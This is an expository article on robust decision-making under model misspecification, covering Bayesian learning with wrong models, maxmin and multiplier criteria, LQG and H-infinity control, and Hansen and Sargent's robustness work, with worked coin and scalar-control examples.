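# Deciding with models you suspect are wrong: robust choice, its cost and its effect on self-confirming errors

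## Models, wrong models and the choices that rest on them

Robust decision theory studies how to choose well with models that may be wrong. Anyone who plans needs a model of what each action will lead to, whether a central bank moving interest rates, an engineer setting up an autopilot or a government choosing a climate policy. These models all leave things out, and the people who use them usually know it. In the textbook approach, the planner sets that knowledge aside when choosing and works out the best action as if one of the models were true. In the robust approach, the planner takes the doubt into account and looks for an action that still does tolerably well if the models are somewhat off. Control engineers developed the idea from the 1970s on, and the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought it into economics around the turn of the century. It has since spread to statistics,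 game theory and machine learning.

Statisticians have long accepted that models are imperfect. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) opens with remarks by two of them. George Box advised in 1976 that since every model is wrong, scientists should look for the important errors before worrying about minor ones. David Cox remarked in 1995 that the word "model" implies simplification. Neither remark shows how to identify the important errors. For someone who has to act, an error's importance depends on how much it worsens the outcome of the decision. A model that fits the data fairly well can still lead to a poor choice.

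### A coin with two candidate models

A *model* here is a probability distribution over outcomes for each action that an agent (whoever is choosing) can take. The *expected payoff* of an action under a model is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities under that model.

Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, gives a simple example. An agent faces repeated tosses of the same coin and, in each round, can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet wins 1, a wrong bet loses 1, and staying out yields 0. The agent considers two models of the coin, one with a 0.9 chance of heads and one with a 0.4 chance. The true chance is 0.6, and the agent's choices don't affect the tosses. Under the 0.9 model, a bet on heads has an expected payoff of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the other expected payoffs are calculated the same way.

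| Action | If the chance of heads is 0.9 | If it is 0.4 | At the true 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bet on tails | −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the agent is a *trusting Bayesian*, meaning that it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then maximises expected payoff as if one of its models were true. Let *w* be the weight it puts on the 0.9 coin. Averaged over the two models, the expected payoff is *w* − 0.2 for a bet on heads and 0.2 − *w* for a bet on tails. The agent starts with equal belief in the two models, so *w* is one half and it begins by betting on heads, which happens to be the right bet.

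The agent then learns by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the weight on each model by the probability of the observed outcome under that model and rescales the weights to sum to one. A head multiplies the odds of the 0.9 coin against the 0.4 coin by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. A tail multiplies them by 0.1/0.6, or one sixth. Ten tosses of the true coin typically give six heads and four tails, which brings the odds to 2.25⁶/6⁴, about 0.1. By then the weight *w* on the 0.9 coin has dropped to 0.09 and the agent has switched to tails. After a hundred tosses with sixty heads, the odds on the 0.9 coin are about one in ten billion.

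### Relative entropy and why the 0.4 coin wins

The standard measure of how badly a model *q* fits a true distribution *p* is *relative entropy*, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a finite number of outcomes *y* it is

$$R(p\|q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

Read it as an average. When *p* generates the data, R(p‖q) is the mean, per observation, of the logarithm of how much more probable the outcome was under *p* than under *q*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. If *q* gives zero probability to something that *p* allows, it is infinite. For the coin, with natural logarithms:

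- From the truth to the 0.9 model: 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) = −0.243 + 0.555 = 0.311, after rounding.
- From the truth to the 0.4 model: 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6) = 0.243 − 0.162 = 0.081.

Relative entropy depends on the order of its arguments. If the true coin had a 0.9 chance of heads and the model a 0.6 chance, it would be 0.226 instead of 0.311. Relative entropy is therefore not a distance in the ordinary sense, though people often call it one.

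The two numbers differ by 0.230, which is the average amount by which each toss lowers the log odds on the 0.9 coin. The agent's beliefs therefore settle on the 0.4 model from any starting weights that give both models some chance. Bayesian updating settles on the candidate with the lowest relative entropy from the truth, even if that candidate is a poor model.

From some round onward the agent always bets on tails, wins four times in ten and loses 0.2 a round on average. It could avoid the loss by not betting, or gain 0.2 a round by betting on heads. Economists call the agent's permanent bet on tails a Berk–Nash equilibrium, a lasting choice that is optimal given the candidate models that best fit the data it produces, even if none of them fits exactly. The 0.9 model fits the tosses far worse than the 0.4 model does, but an agent who believed it would bet on heads and make money. Lanzani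 concludes that a good statistical fit need not lead to good decisions.

The agent can see the evidence against its belief the whole time. In a thousand tosses it expects about 400 heads and sees about 600, nearly thirteen standard deviations more. A trusting Bayesian doesn't use this mismatch to question its list of models, because Bayes' rule only moves weight between the models on the list, and a model that starts with zero weight keeps zero weight.

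With a coin, the agent could avoid this problem by starting with a longer list of models. A single number describes the coin, so an agent who gave some weight to every value between 0 and 1 would learn the truth. Outside such simple cases, the list cannot cover every possibility. Lanzani argues that in complex settings with many variables, people have to simplify before they can learn or optimise at all, and he doubts that a central bank has any model economy that perfectly describes output and inflation. A longer list may bring the best candidate closer to the truth, but the agent would still have reason to ask what happens if that candidate is wrong.

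### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

The agent in the example can be unsure about three things, and their usual names follow Hansen and Marinacci (2016), *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*. Formenti (2026) states the division carefully in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*.

- *Risk* is uncertainty about outcomes when the probabilities are known. An agent who knows that the coin has a 0.6 chance of heads still does not know how the next toss will fall.
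- *Ambiguity* is not knowing which of several candidate models is true, while trusting that one of them is. An agent who is sure that the coin is either the 0.9 coin or the 0.4 coin faces ambiguity.
- *Misspecification* is the situation in which none of the candidates is the true model. With a true chance of 0.6, this is the agent's actual predicament.

Hansen and Marinacci (2017), in *Risk, Ambiguity and Model Misspecification*, divide uncertainty the same way, into uncertainty within a model, across models and about models.

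Ambiguity and misspecification are easy to confuse because both involve not having the right probabilities, but they respond differently to evidence. In the coin example, the ambiguity disappears within a hundred tosses or so, when the agent has almost ruled out the 0.9 coin. The misspecification, a relative entropy of 0.081 from the truth to the best candidate, stays the same however many more times the coin is tossed. Some writers therefore define ambiguity without assuming that the true model is among the candidates. *Misspecification Averse Preferences* (Maselli, 2025) defines it as uncertainty about which model fits best, and misspecification as the further worry that even the best-fitting model describes the world poorly. Under these definitions an agent can have both doubts at once, which is probably normal for anyone making a serious decision.

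### Wald, Savage, Ellsberg, and Gilboa and Schmeidler

Four contributions made between 1950 and 1989 shaped nearly all later work on choosing under such doubts. All four deal mainly with ambiguity, and formal decision theory took up misspecification only later.

The statistician Abraham Wald, whose book on decision functions appeared in 1950, put no probabilities on the models. He worked out the expected result of each decision rule under each model. One rule beats another outright only if it does at least as well under every model and better under at least one. This test leaves many rules unranked. In the table above, no action beats any other across both the 0.9 and the 0.4 columns. Wald's minimax principle then picks the rule whose worst result is least bad. For the coin, the worst results are −0.2 for heads, −0.8 for tails and 0 for staying out, so the agent stays out. Wald's framework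 assumes that the true model is on the list, and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues identify this as the assumption to drop.

In 1954, by contrast, Leonard Savage listed conditions on a person's preferences between uncertain prospects and proved that anyone who meets them acts as if maximising expected payoff under a single probability distribution. In a one-off choice, such a person averages over the models they consider possible, and doubt about which is right has no further effect. If they think a coin is equally likely to have a 0.9 or a 0.4 chance of heads, they bet on it exactly as if they knew the chance was 0.65. Savage meant his theory for the "small world" that a person has actually described, not the "grand world" that the description simplifies. Lanzani reads him as advising people to use Bayesian updating inside the small world while monitoring how well the simplification holds up.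 In a 1957 letter to the philosopher Karl Popper, partly reprinted in Hansen and Sargent's *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, Savage wrote that he would gladly adopt a good mathematical model of vagueness but despaired of finding one.

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg challenged the use of a single probability distribution with an example. An urn holds 90 balls, 30 of them red and the other 60 black or yellow in an unknown mixture, and people bet on the color of one ball drawn from it. Many people would rather bet on red than on black. Many of the same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Under a single distribution, the first choice makes sense only if red is more likely than black, and the second only if black is more likely than red. In each pair people prefer the bet with a known chance of winning, 30 in 90 for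 the first and 60 in 90 for the second. Ellsberg argued that such people are behaving deliberately and consistently, and that many reasonable people have no wish to conform to Savage's axioms. Formenti notes that later experiments have repeatedly found the same pattern, and he defends it as reasonable, at least when the stakes are high.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler supplied the matching theory in 1989. They weakened Savage's conditions and showed that the resulting preferences rank actions by the *maxmin criterion*, that is, by their lowest expected payoff over a fixed set *C* of probability distributions:

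$$V(a) = \min_{p \in C} \; E_p[u(a,y)],$$

where *u*(*a*, *y*) is the payoff from action *a* when the outcome is *y*. If *C* contains one distribution, this is Savage's theory again. For Ellsberg's urn, let *C* contain every possible mixture. A unit bet on red is then worth 1/3 and a bet on black is worth 0, since there may be no black balls. "Black or yellow" is worth 2/3, against 1/3 for "red or yellow". Both of the puzzling choices come out as people make them.

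The maxmin criterion gives the coin bettor the same advice as Wald's principle, which is to stay out, and so saves it the 0.2 a round that the trusting Bayesian loses. This is partly luck. The true chance of 0.6 lies between the two candidates, so the true payoff of any action cannot fall below the worse of its payoffs under those two. If the candidates were 0.9 and 0.7 and the true chance were 0.4, maxmin would not protect the bettor. The worst case for heads would be a gain of 0.4 a round, so the agent would bet on heads in every round and lose 0.2 a round. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues accordingly call an agent who uses maxmin over its own candidates neutral towards misspecification, since it is cautious about which candidate is true but does not allow for the possibility that none of them is.

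The natural fix is to widen the set, but this soon goes too far. If *C* contains every coin bias from 0 to 1, the worst case for either bet is a certain loss of 1, and the agent will never bet. Hansen and Marinacci note that someone who knew exactly how a model was wrong would fix it, but that allowing for too many possible errors may leave little of value to say. A cautious planner wants something in between, which gives much weight to errors close to the model and little to far-fetched ones. The best-known way to do this is Hansen and Sargent's multiplier criterion, which penalizes each alternative model in proportion to its relative entropy from the model in use.

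### What hedging costs, and what it does to errors

An agent loses the most by being cautious when its doubts were unfounded. If the coin really is the 0.9 coin, the trusting Bayesian soon learns this and earns 0.8 a round. An agent who keeps applying the maxmin criterion to its two original candidates stays out and earns nothing, however many heads it sees. If the 0.4 coin is the true one, it gives up 0.2 a round. Hansen and Sargent point out more generally that a planner who looks only at best guesses will miss dangers worth considering, and one who looks only at bad outcomes may choose extreme policies that do poorly in ordinary times. How much does an agent lose by hedging when its model is right, and can it hedge in a way that keeps the loss small?

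The other question, about learning, is whether hedging against wrong models removes the errors that an agent's own behaviour keeps in place or helps them to last. In the original example, the trusting Bayesian keeps making losing bets on tails even though it sees the tosses that contradict its belief, and caution stops those bets. If the agent instead sees the coin only in rounds when it bets, the trusting Bayesian bets in every round and keeps learning. The maxmin agent stays out of the first round, so it sees no evidence that could change its mind and stays out of every later round, even if heads would have paid 0.8 each time.

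## Control engineering learns to allow for model error, 1973 to the 1990s

A controller is a rule that turns measurements into corrections, such as an autopilot's movements of a rudder. Control engineers work out the rule from a model of the machine, and by the 1960s they had a method for computing the best rule for a given model. In the late 1970s they realized that this rule could make a slightly different machine unstable.

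### Optimal control and what it took for granted

The method applies to linear systems with quadratic costs. At time *t* the system has a state *x*ₜ, a list of numbers such as position and speed, expressed as deviations from their desired values. The engineer chooses a control *u*ₜ, and the state moves to

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t.$$

The matrix *A* describes how the state evolves by itself, *B* describes the effect of the control, and *w*ₜ is normally distributed noise. Each period adds a cost that weighs squared deviations against squared control effort, and the engineer minimizes the expected total by working backwards from the last period. At every step, a matrix of weights on the next state sums up all later costs, and the best control is a fixed multiple of the current state. *Optimal feedback solutions to the disturbance attenuation regulator* (Rawlings and Mannini, 2025) dates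 the foundations to Richard Bellman's work of 1957 and Rudolf Kálmán's of 1960.

The best rule doesn't depend on the size of the noise, so the engineer can work it out as if there were none. This property is called *certainty equivalence*. If the instruments don't measure the whole state, the engineer adds a Kalman filter, which predicts the state from the model, corrects the prediction with each measurement and passes the estimate to the same rule. The combination is called linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, or LQG. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Control System Design*, attribute its popularity partly to its convenient formulas and note its use in the space programme and in aircraft design, where good models were often available.

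LQG allows for risk in the form of random noise, but it assumes that *A*, *B* and the noise distribution are exactly right. Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, describe nearly all control theory before about 1975 the same way. They add that control theorists then found that such policies sometimes performed much worse than they should have.

### Doyle's example

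One measure of how much model error a controller can tolerate is its *gain margin*. Suppose the control acts *m* times as strongly as the model assumes, so that *m* = 1 if the model is right. The gain margin is the range of *m* over which the system stays stable, meaning that deviations die out. Safonov and Athans (1977), in *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators*, showed that the optimal rule is robust to large errors of this and other kinds when the controller sees the whole state. In the standard case, the system stays stable for any *m* above one half.

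It was natural to hope for a similar guarantee with a Kalman filter in the loop. The abstract of Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, reads in full: "There are none." John Doyle proved it with a system that has two state variables, one control and one measurement. Let *q* be the cost weight on deviations, with a weight of 1 on control effort, and let *σ* be the intensity of the noise that disturbs the system, with measurement noise of intensity 1. Write *f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*) and *d* = 2 + √(4 + *σ*). The system can be stable only if

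$$1 - \frac{d+f-4}{2df} \;<\; m \;<\; 1 + \frac{1}{df}.$$

With *q* = *σ* = 1, this range runs from 0.875 to 1.056, so a control that acts 6% more strongly than the model assumes makes the system unstable. With *q* = *σ* = 10,000, the upper limit is 1.0001. As *q* and *σ* grow further, the range shrinks toward the single point *m* = 1.

A high *q* makes the controller react strongly to the estimated state, and a high *σ* makes the filter react strongly to each measurement. The filter also predicts the effect of every control as if *m* were 1. When *m* is not 1, the prediction error makes the estimate wrong, and the controller responds to that estimate. Doyle remarked that engineers often raised *q* and *σ* as a rule of thumb for improving a design.

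Doyle's example shows that a controller can be optimal for its model and still fail on a nearby one, and he concluded that engineers have to test the margins of each design. One example cannot show that LQG controllers are usually fragile, and many have comfortable margins.

### Exponential costs and the phantom opponent

Five years earlier, Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, had changed the objective itself. Instead of the expected cost *C*, David Jacobson's controller minimises the expected value of exp(*λC*), where *λ* > 0 sets how much large costs matter. Put back on the scale of costs, the criterion is

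$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln E\left[\exp(\lambda C)\right].$$

If the cost is 0 or 2 with equal chances, the average is 1, but this criterion gives 1.43 for *λ* = 1. For small *λ*, the criterion is roughly the mean plus *λ*/2 times the variance. The best rule is still linear in the state, but it now depends on the size of the noise, so certainty equivalence fails. *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control* (Whittle, 1981) generalised this work and found that a modified form of certainty equivalence still holds, as does a version of the Kalman filter.

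Jacobson also found that the same rule solves a game without any randomness. The reason is easiest to see with a single noise term *w* of variance *s*². The expectation is an integral over *w*, and apart from a constant the integrand is the exponential of *λC* − *w*²/(2*s*²). The cost is quadratic in *w*, so the whole exponent is quadratic too. If it curves downwards, the integral equals a constant times the exponential of the exponent's highest value. Minimising the expected exponential cost is therefore the same as minimising

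$$\max_w \left[\, C - \theta w^2 \right], \qquad \theta = \frac{1}{2\lambda s^2}.$$

It is as if an opponent chose the disturbance *w* to raise the loss, but incurred a penalty of *θw²* for doing so. A high *λ*, meaning great sensitivity to risk, reduces the penalty for large disturbances. Peter Whittle called this opponent the "phantom other", according to *Risk Sensitive Utility* (2023), a set of lecture notes based on a book of his.

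### H-infinity control

H-infinity control reaches the same game without any probabilities. Let *z* stand for everything the engineer wants to keep small, that is, the weighted deviations and control effort. Call the sum of a signal's squares over time its energy. For a system that starts with no deviation, the H-infinity norm is the square root of the largest possible ratio of the energy of *z* to the energy of the disturbance. An engineer who keeps this norm at or below a level *γ* has a guarantee for every disturbance:

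$$\sum_t |z_t|^2 - \gamma^2 \sum_t |w_t|^2 \le 0.$$

The engineer checks the guarantee by letting an opponent make the left side as large as possible. This is the game from the previous section, played over many periods, with *γ*² as the penalty *θ*.

Mannini and Rawlings (2026), in *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator I-A*, trace worst-case problems of this kind back to Boris Bulgakov, who in the 1940s asked how far bounded inputs could push a system off course. Soviet researchers turned such problems into games in the early 1960s, but progress stalled because the standard optimisation methods could miss the solution. Interest returned in 1981, when George Zames restated the problem in terms of frequencies. Glover and Doyle (1988), in *Relations between H_∞ and risk sensitive controllers*, then connected this work to Whittle's by showing that, among the many controllers that can meet the same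 bound, the one that maximises a certain entropy integral is the long-run risk-sensitive controller. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design*, use the same equivalence to train controllers by trial and error. Reinforcement learning also has a related game, the robust Markov decision process.

An error in the model can also be treated as a disturbance. If the control acts *m* times as strongly as assumed, the next state contains *mBu* instead of *Bu*, which is the same as adding a disturbance of (*m* − 1)*Bu*. Unlike random noise, this disturbance depends on what the controller does, but a guarantee that covers every disturbance still covers it. Başar and Bernhard (2008), in *A General Introduction to Minimax (H∞-Optimal) Designs*, accordingly describe the aim as acceptable performance for a family of machines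 instead of a single one.

### One scalar case in full

Let the state be a single number *x*. The controller chooses *u*, the next state is *x* + *u* + *w*, and the aim is to keep *u*² plus the square of the next state small. An engineer who trusts the model sets *w* to zero and minimises *u*² + (*x* + *u*)², which gives *u* = −*x*/2. The control effort and the remaining deviation are then equal in size.

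Now let the opponent choose *w* after seeing *u*, at a charge of *θw*². The opponent maximises

$$(x+u+w)^2 - \theta w^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives *x* + *u* + *w* = *θw*, so that

$$w = \frac{x+u}{\theta-1}.$$

This is a maximum only if *θ* > 1. The next state is then *θ*(*x* + *u*)/(*θ* − 1). Putting both into the opponent's objective gives

$$\frac{\theta^2 - \theta}{(\theta-1)^2}\,(x+u)^2 = \kappa\,(x+u)^2, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\theta}{\theta-1}.$$

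The opponent's whole effect is to raise the weight on the next state from 1 to *κ*. The controller therefore minimises *u*² + *κ*(*x* + *u*)², and the rule is

$$u = -\frac{\kappa}{1+\kappa}\,x = -\frac{\theta}{2\theta-1}\,x.$$

For a starting state of *x* = 1 this gives:

| Penalty *θ* | Weight *κ* | Control *u* | Worst *w* | Next state if *w* occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (trust) | 1 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
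| 10 | 1.11 | −0.53 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1.1 | 11 | −0.92 | 0.83 | 0.92 |

With *θ* = 2 the rule is −2*x*/3, a third stronger than the trusting rule. Caution led the coin bettor not to bet, but here it leads the engineer to act more strongly, because a weak control would leave a large deviation for the opponent to enlarge. When *x* = 1, the control is −2/3 and the worst disturbance is 1/3, which is also the error the engineer would see if the control worked at half strength.

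The stronger push wastes effort if no disturbance comes, but it lowers the guaranteed limit on the cost. With *θ* = 2, the robust rule keeps the cost at or below (2/3)*x*² + 2*w*² for every *w*. The best such limit for the trusting rule is (3/4)*x*² + 2*w*². The penalty *θ* is the rate at which the limit rises with the square of the disturbance.

An engineer may find it more natural to limit the disturbance than to penalize it. Suppose *w* can be at most *c* in either direction. If *x* is larger than *c*, the best control is −(*x* + *c*)/2, which is the trusting rule applied as if the worst disturbance had already pushed the state out to *x* + *c*. For *x* = 1 and *c* = 1/3 this is −2/3, the same action as with a penalty of 2. At other starting states the same limit corresponds to a different penalty, *θ* = (1 + *x*/*c*)/2. The control is then no longer a fixed fraction of the state, as Rawlings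 and Mannini show for linear systems in general.

### Why the problem breaks down at θ = 1

The opponent's objective can be written as (*x* + *u*)² + 2(*x* + *u*)*w* + (1 − *θ*)*w*². Each unit of *w*² adds one unit to the cost and incurs a penalty of *θ*. When *θ* is above 1, the penalty on a large enough disturbance exceeds the cost it adds, so there is a worst disturbance. At *θ* = 1 the *w*² terms cancel, and the opponent can raise the objective without limit unless *u* = −*x*. That control is also the limit of the rule as *θ* falls to 1. Below 1 the worst case is infinite for every control, so the criterion cannot rank them.

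The formula −*θx*/(2*θ* − 1) still gives numbers for penalties between 1/2 and 1, but they are meaningless because no worst disturbance exists. *Risk Sensitive Utility* uses Whittle's term "neurotic breakdown" for pessimism strong enough to override everything known about the noise. The notes place this breakdown where the formula becomes infinite, at *θ* = 1/2 in this example, although Jacobson's expected exponential cost is already infinite at *θ* = 1.

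The threshold is also the lowest ratio that any rule can guarantee, because the controller acts before the disturbance arrives. If *x* = 0 and the controller does nothing, the next state is *w* and the cost is *w*², a ratio of 1.

The threshold rises with the number of periods, because a disturbance in one period also raises costs in later ones. If the same cost recurs in each period, the penalty must exceed about 1.71 for two periods, and the threshold approaches 2 as the horizon lengthens. A penalty of 2, which gave a moderate rule for one period, is exactly at the threshold over an indefinite future.

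The opponent in the many-period game is also more strategic than most real disturbances. Mannini and Rawlings (2026), in *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator II*, object that a single energy limit for the whole horizon lets the opponent save its energy for when it will do the most damage, while weather and measurement noise have no memory or foresight. They prefer a separate limit for each period. When they simulated a car suspension and a chemical reactor under various disturbances, the ordinary quadratic controller did better than the robust one in about 70% of cases for each system. Those figures don't measure the size of the losses, which would matter more to a designer who fears rare failures.

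## Hansen and Sargent's multiplier criterion, 1995 to 2008

Macroeconomists adopted optimal control in the 1970s to describe households, firms and governments that plan ahead. The method assumes that the planner's model is right, and engineers were finding out in the same decade how badly its rules could fail when the model was wrong. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who had helped to build this kind of economics, later borrowed the engineers' remedy, robust control.

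### Agents who never doubt their model

The assumption suited rational expectations, which John Muth had proposed in 1961. Under it, people in an economic model forecast with the same probabilities that the model generates. In such a model, households that save against a fall in income know exactly how likely each fall is. Economists defend this by arguing that people would notice and correct any easily detected forecasting error. They also wanted to rule out theories in which the economist understands the economy better than the people in it.

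Rational expectations models credit people with too much knowledge. In a 2005 interview with the economists Evans and Honkapohja, Sargent pointed out that the people in a typical model know its true parameters, while the econometrician has to estimate them. Econometricians who test such models thoroughly often reject them. Robert Lucas and Edward Prescott, two leading figures in the rational expectations movement, told Sargent in the early 1980s that his tests were rejecting too many good models. Economists therefore doubted their models but assumed that the people in them had no doubts. Sargent described robust control as a way to "let our agents share the experiences of econometricians".

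Sargent traced part of the project to a dispute over seasonal data. He had argued that an econometrician with a rational expectations model should never use seasonally adjusted figures, which is correct if the model is right. His colleague Christopher Sims replied in a 1976 memo that considered a model that explains long-run saving well but the Christmas rush badly. Standard estimation fits the model to whatever varies most in the data, so a large Christmas rush can distort the other estimates, and removing it first can improve them. Hansen and Sargent largely accepted this argument in a 1993 paper, but Sims became a critic of their work on robustness. According to Sargent, Sims thinks it unwise to leave Savage's framework, which uses a single probability distribution, when one could represent the same fears within it.

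Hansen and Sargent's first step towards robustness was a technical paper of 1995, *Discounted Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Control*, which adapted Jacobson and Whittle's exponential cost functions to problems that discount the future. They then interpreted the exponential as representing doubt about the model, and developed the approach at book length in *Robustness* (Hansen and Sargent, 2007).

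### The criterion and its closed form

The agent has one nominal model *q*. The multiplier criterion gives an action *a* the value

$$V(a) = \min_p \Big\{ E_p[u(a,y)] + \theta\, R(p\|q) \Big\}, \qquad \theta > 0.$$

The criterion acts as if an adversary chose the distribution *p* to make the sum in braces as low as possible. Moving *p* away from *q* can lower the expected payoff, but it adds a penalty of *θ* per unit of relative entropy. The adversary therefore moves *p* away from *q* only while the further fall in expected payoff exceeds the added penalty. The maxmin criterion has no penalty inside its set of models and excludes every model outside it, whereas here the penalty rises gradually as *p* moves away from *q*.

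R(p‖q) treats *p* as the truth, so the adversary's penalty is small for alternatives that the data would take a long time to expose. With a nominal model of 0.4 for heads, the penalty is 0.081*θ* for a 0.6 coin and 0.551*θ* for a 0.9 coin. The penalty is infinite for an alternative that allows an event *q* rules out, so no value of *θ* protects the agent against such an event. In *Robustness and Uncertainty Aversion*, Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2002) deliberately impose a similar restriction on the alternatives, to capture the idea that they are hard to detect in finite data.

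The minimum has a simple formula. Write *u*(*y*) for the payoff of the action under study, and define a new distribution by reweighting *q*:

$$p^*(y) = \frac{q(y)\,e^{-u(y)/\theta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = E_q\!\left[e^{-u(y)/\theta}\right].$$

Dividing by *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the payoff in terms of *p**:

$$u(y) = -\theta \ln Z - \theta \ln\frac{p^*(y)}{q(y)}.$$

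Now take any distribution *p*, average both sides under it, and add θR(p‖q). The terms in ln *q* cancel, which leaves

$$E_p[u] + \theta R(p\|q) = -\theta \ln Z + \theta R(p\|p^*).$$

Only the last term depends on *p*. It is zero at *p* = *p** and positive everywhere else, so the minimum equals

$$V(a) = -\theta \ln E_q\!\left[e^{-u(a,y)/\theta}\right].$$

The worst-case model is therefore the nominal model with more weight on the bad outcomes. If one outcome has a payoff *θ* lower than another, the reweighting multiplies its relative odds by *e*, about 2.7. When *θ* is large, the odds hardly change and *V* is close to the ordinary expected payoff. As *θ* falls towards zero, *V* falls towards the payoff of the worst outcome possible under *q*.

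With payoffs as negative costs and *λ* = 1/*θ*, this is Jacobson's exponential criterion with the sign reversed. QuantEcon's online lecture *Risk and Model Uncertainty* shows that it reduces to the mean payoff minus the variance divided by 2*θ* when payoffs are normally distributed. The same formula thus describes both an agent who dislikes risk and trusts the model and an agent who distrusts the model. In an example with logarithmic utility and normally distributed growth from Hansen and Miao's *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (2018), doubt with a penalty of *θ* lowers the value of a gamble exactly as much as raising the agent's coefficient of risk aversion from 1 to 1 + 1/*θ*. In the interview, Sargent made the same point about asset prices, where fear of a wrong model can look like strong risk aversion. An observer can't tell the two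 apart from one choice, but the agent can ask whether a model is off by as much as the worst case supposes, while they can hardly argue about their taste for risk.

### The coin with a nominal model of 0.4

The trusting Bayesian loses 0.2 a round by betting on tails, because it has settled on a 0.4 chance of heads when the true chance is 0.6. Suppose the agent keeps 0.4 as its nominal model but ranks actions by the multiplier criterion. The figures below are a new calculation that applies the closed form to Lanzani's coin, and none of the papers discussed contains them. A bet on tails has the value

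$$V(\text{tails}) = -\theta \ln\!\left(0.6\,e^{-1/\theta} + 0.4\,e^{1/\theta}\right).$$

| Penalty *θ* | Worst-case chance of heads | Expected payoff in the worst case | Charge θR(p‖q) | Value of betting on tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (trust) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2.47 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.83 | −0.66 | 0.39 | −0.27 |

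Staying out always pays 0, so its value is 0 at every *θ*. The agent switches when the value of tails reaches 0, which happens when the expression inside the logarithm equals 1. With *x* = exp(1/*θ*), this condition is 0.6/*x* + 0.4*x* = 1. Its solutions are *x* = 1, the case of complete trust, and *x* = 1.5. The agent therefore bets on tails if *θ* is above 1/ln 1.5, about 2.47, and stays out if it is below.

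At the switching point, the worst-case chance of heads is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. This equals the true chance only by coincidence, because the worst-case calculation uses no information about the real coin. For any even-money bet, the worst-case chance of losing at the switching point is one minus the nominal chance of losing, so a nominal chance of 0.3 would have given 0.7.

Doubt keeps this agent from losing 0.2 a round, but it never leads the agent to the best action, which is to bet on heads. Under the nominal model that bet has an expected payoff of −0.2, and the adversary can only lower it. An agent who hedges around a bad nominal model can learn to avoid the bets that look good under that model, but the criterion gives it no reason to take the opposite ones.

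The penalty is in the same units as the payoffs, so its effect depends on the stakes. With *θ* = 5 and a stake of 1, betting on tails is worth 0.10. Doubling the stake cuts that to 0.005, and tripling it makes it −0.28. A *θ* that suits small bets may make decisions about large ones much too cautious.

### What the adversary is for

One QuantEcon lecture calls the adversary in robust control imaginary and asks readers not to regard the decision-maker as paranoid. Some of the adversary's names can suggest that the agent believes the world is out to get it. The paper by Hansen and colleagues uses "malevolent nature", and another QuantEcon lecture uses "evil alter ego".

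The adversary can't be a description of nature, because it changes the probabilities to suit each plan in order to find where that plan is weak. In the coin example with *θ* = 5, the worst-case chance of heads is 0.50 if the agent bets on tails and 0.31 if it bets on heads. The real coin's chance of heads doesn't depend on the bet. Hansen, Sargent and others examined at length the separate question of whether the agent can still treat the worst-case model of its chosen plan as a belief.

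What the agent gets from the exercise is a guarantee. Since *V*(*a*) is the lowest value of the sum, it follows that for every distribution *p*

$$E_p[u(a,y)] \;\ge\; V(a) - \theta R(p\|q).$$

In *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, Hansen and Sargent use a bound of this kind to explain *θ* as the most that the guaranteed payoff can drop per unit of relative entropy between the nominal model and the truth. For the bet on tails at *θ* = 5 and the true 0.6 coin, the bound is 0.10 − 5 × 0.081, or about −0.30, while the actual expected payoff is −0.20. Lowering *θ* to 2.47 gives a bound of 0 − 0.20, which equals the actual payoff because the true coin is then the worst case.

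The nominal model *q* is the agent's best approximation, supported by reasons and usually by data, and the agent measures every departure from it. The alternative distributions have no such support. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call them statistical artifacts, which the agent uses to work out what misspecification could do. The agent does not need to think any particular alternative is likely. It does have to think the truth is near *q*, because the guarantee gives little protection if the relative entropy from the truth to *q* is large, as it can be when the nominal model is badly chosen.

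### A limit on entropy instead of a charge

An agent may find it easier to say how wrong a model could be than to put a price on error. The constraint criterion lets the adversary use any distribution within a fixed relative entropy *η* of the nominal model, free of charge:

$$V_\eta(a) = \min_{p:\,R(p\|q)\le\eta} E_p[u(a,y)].$$

This is the maxmin criterion of Gilboa and Schmeidler, with a ball around *q* as the set of distributions. Their theory doesn't specify which distributions the set should contain, and robust control offers one way to choose them.

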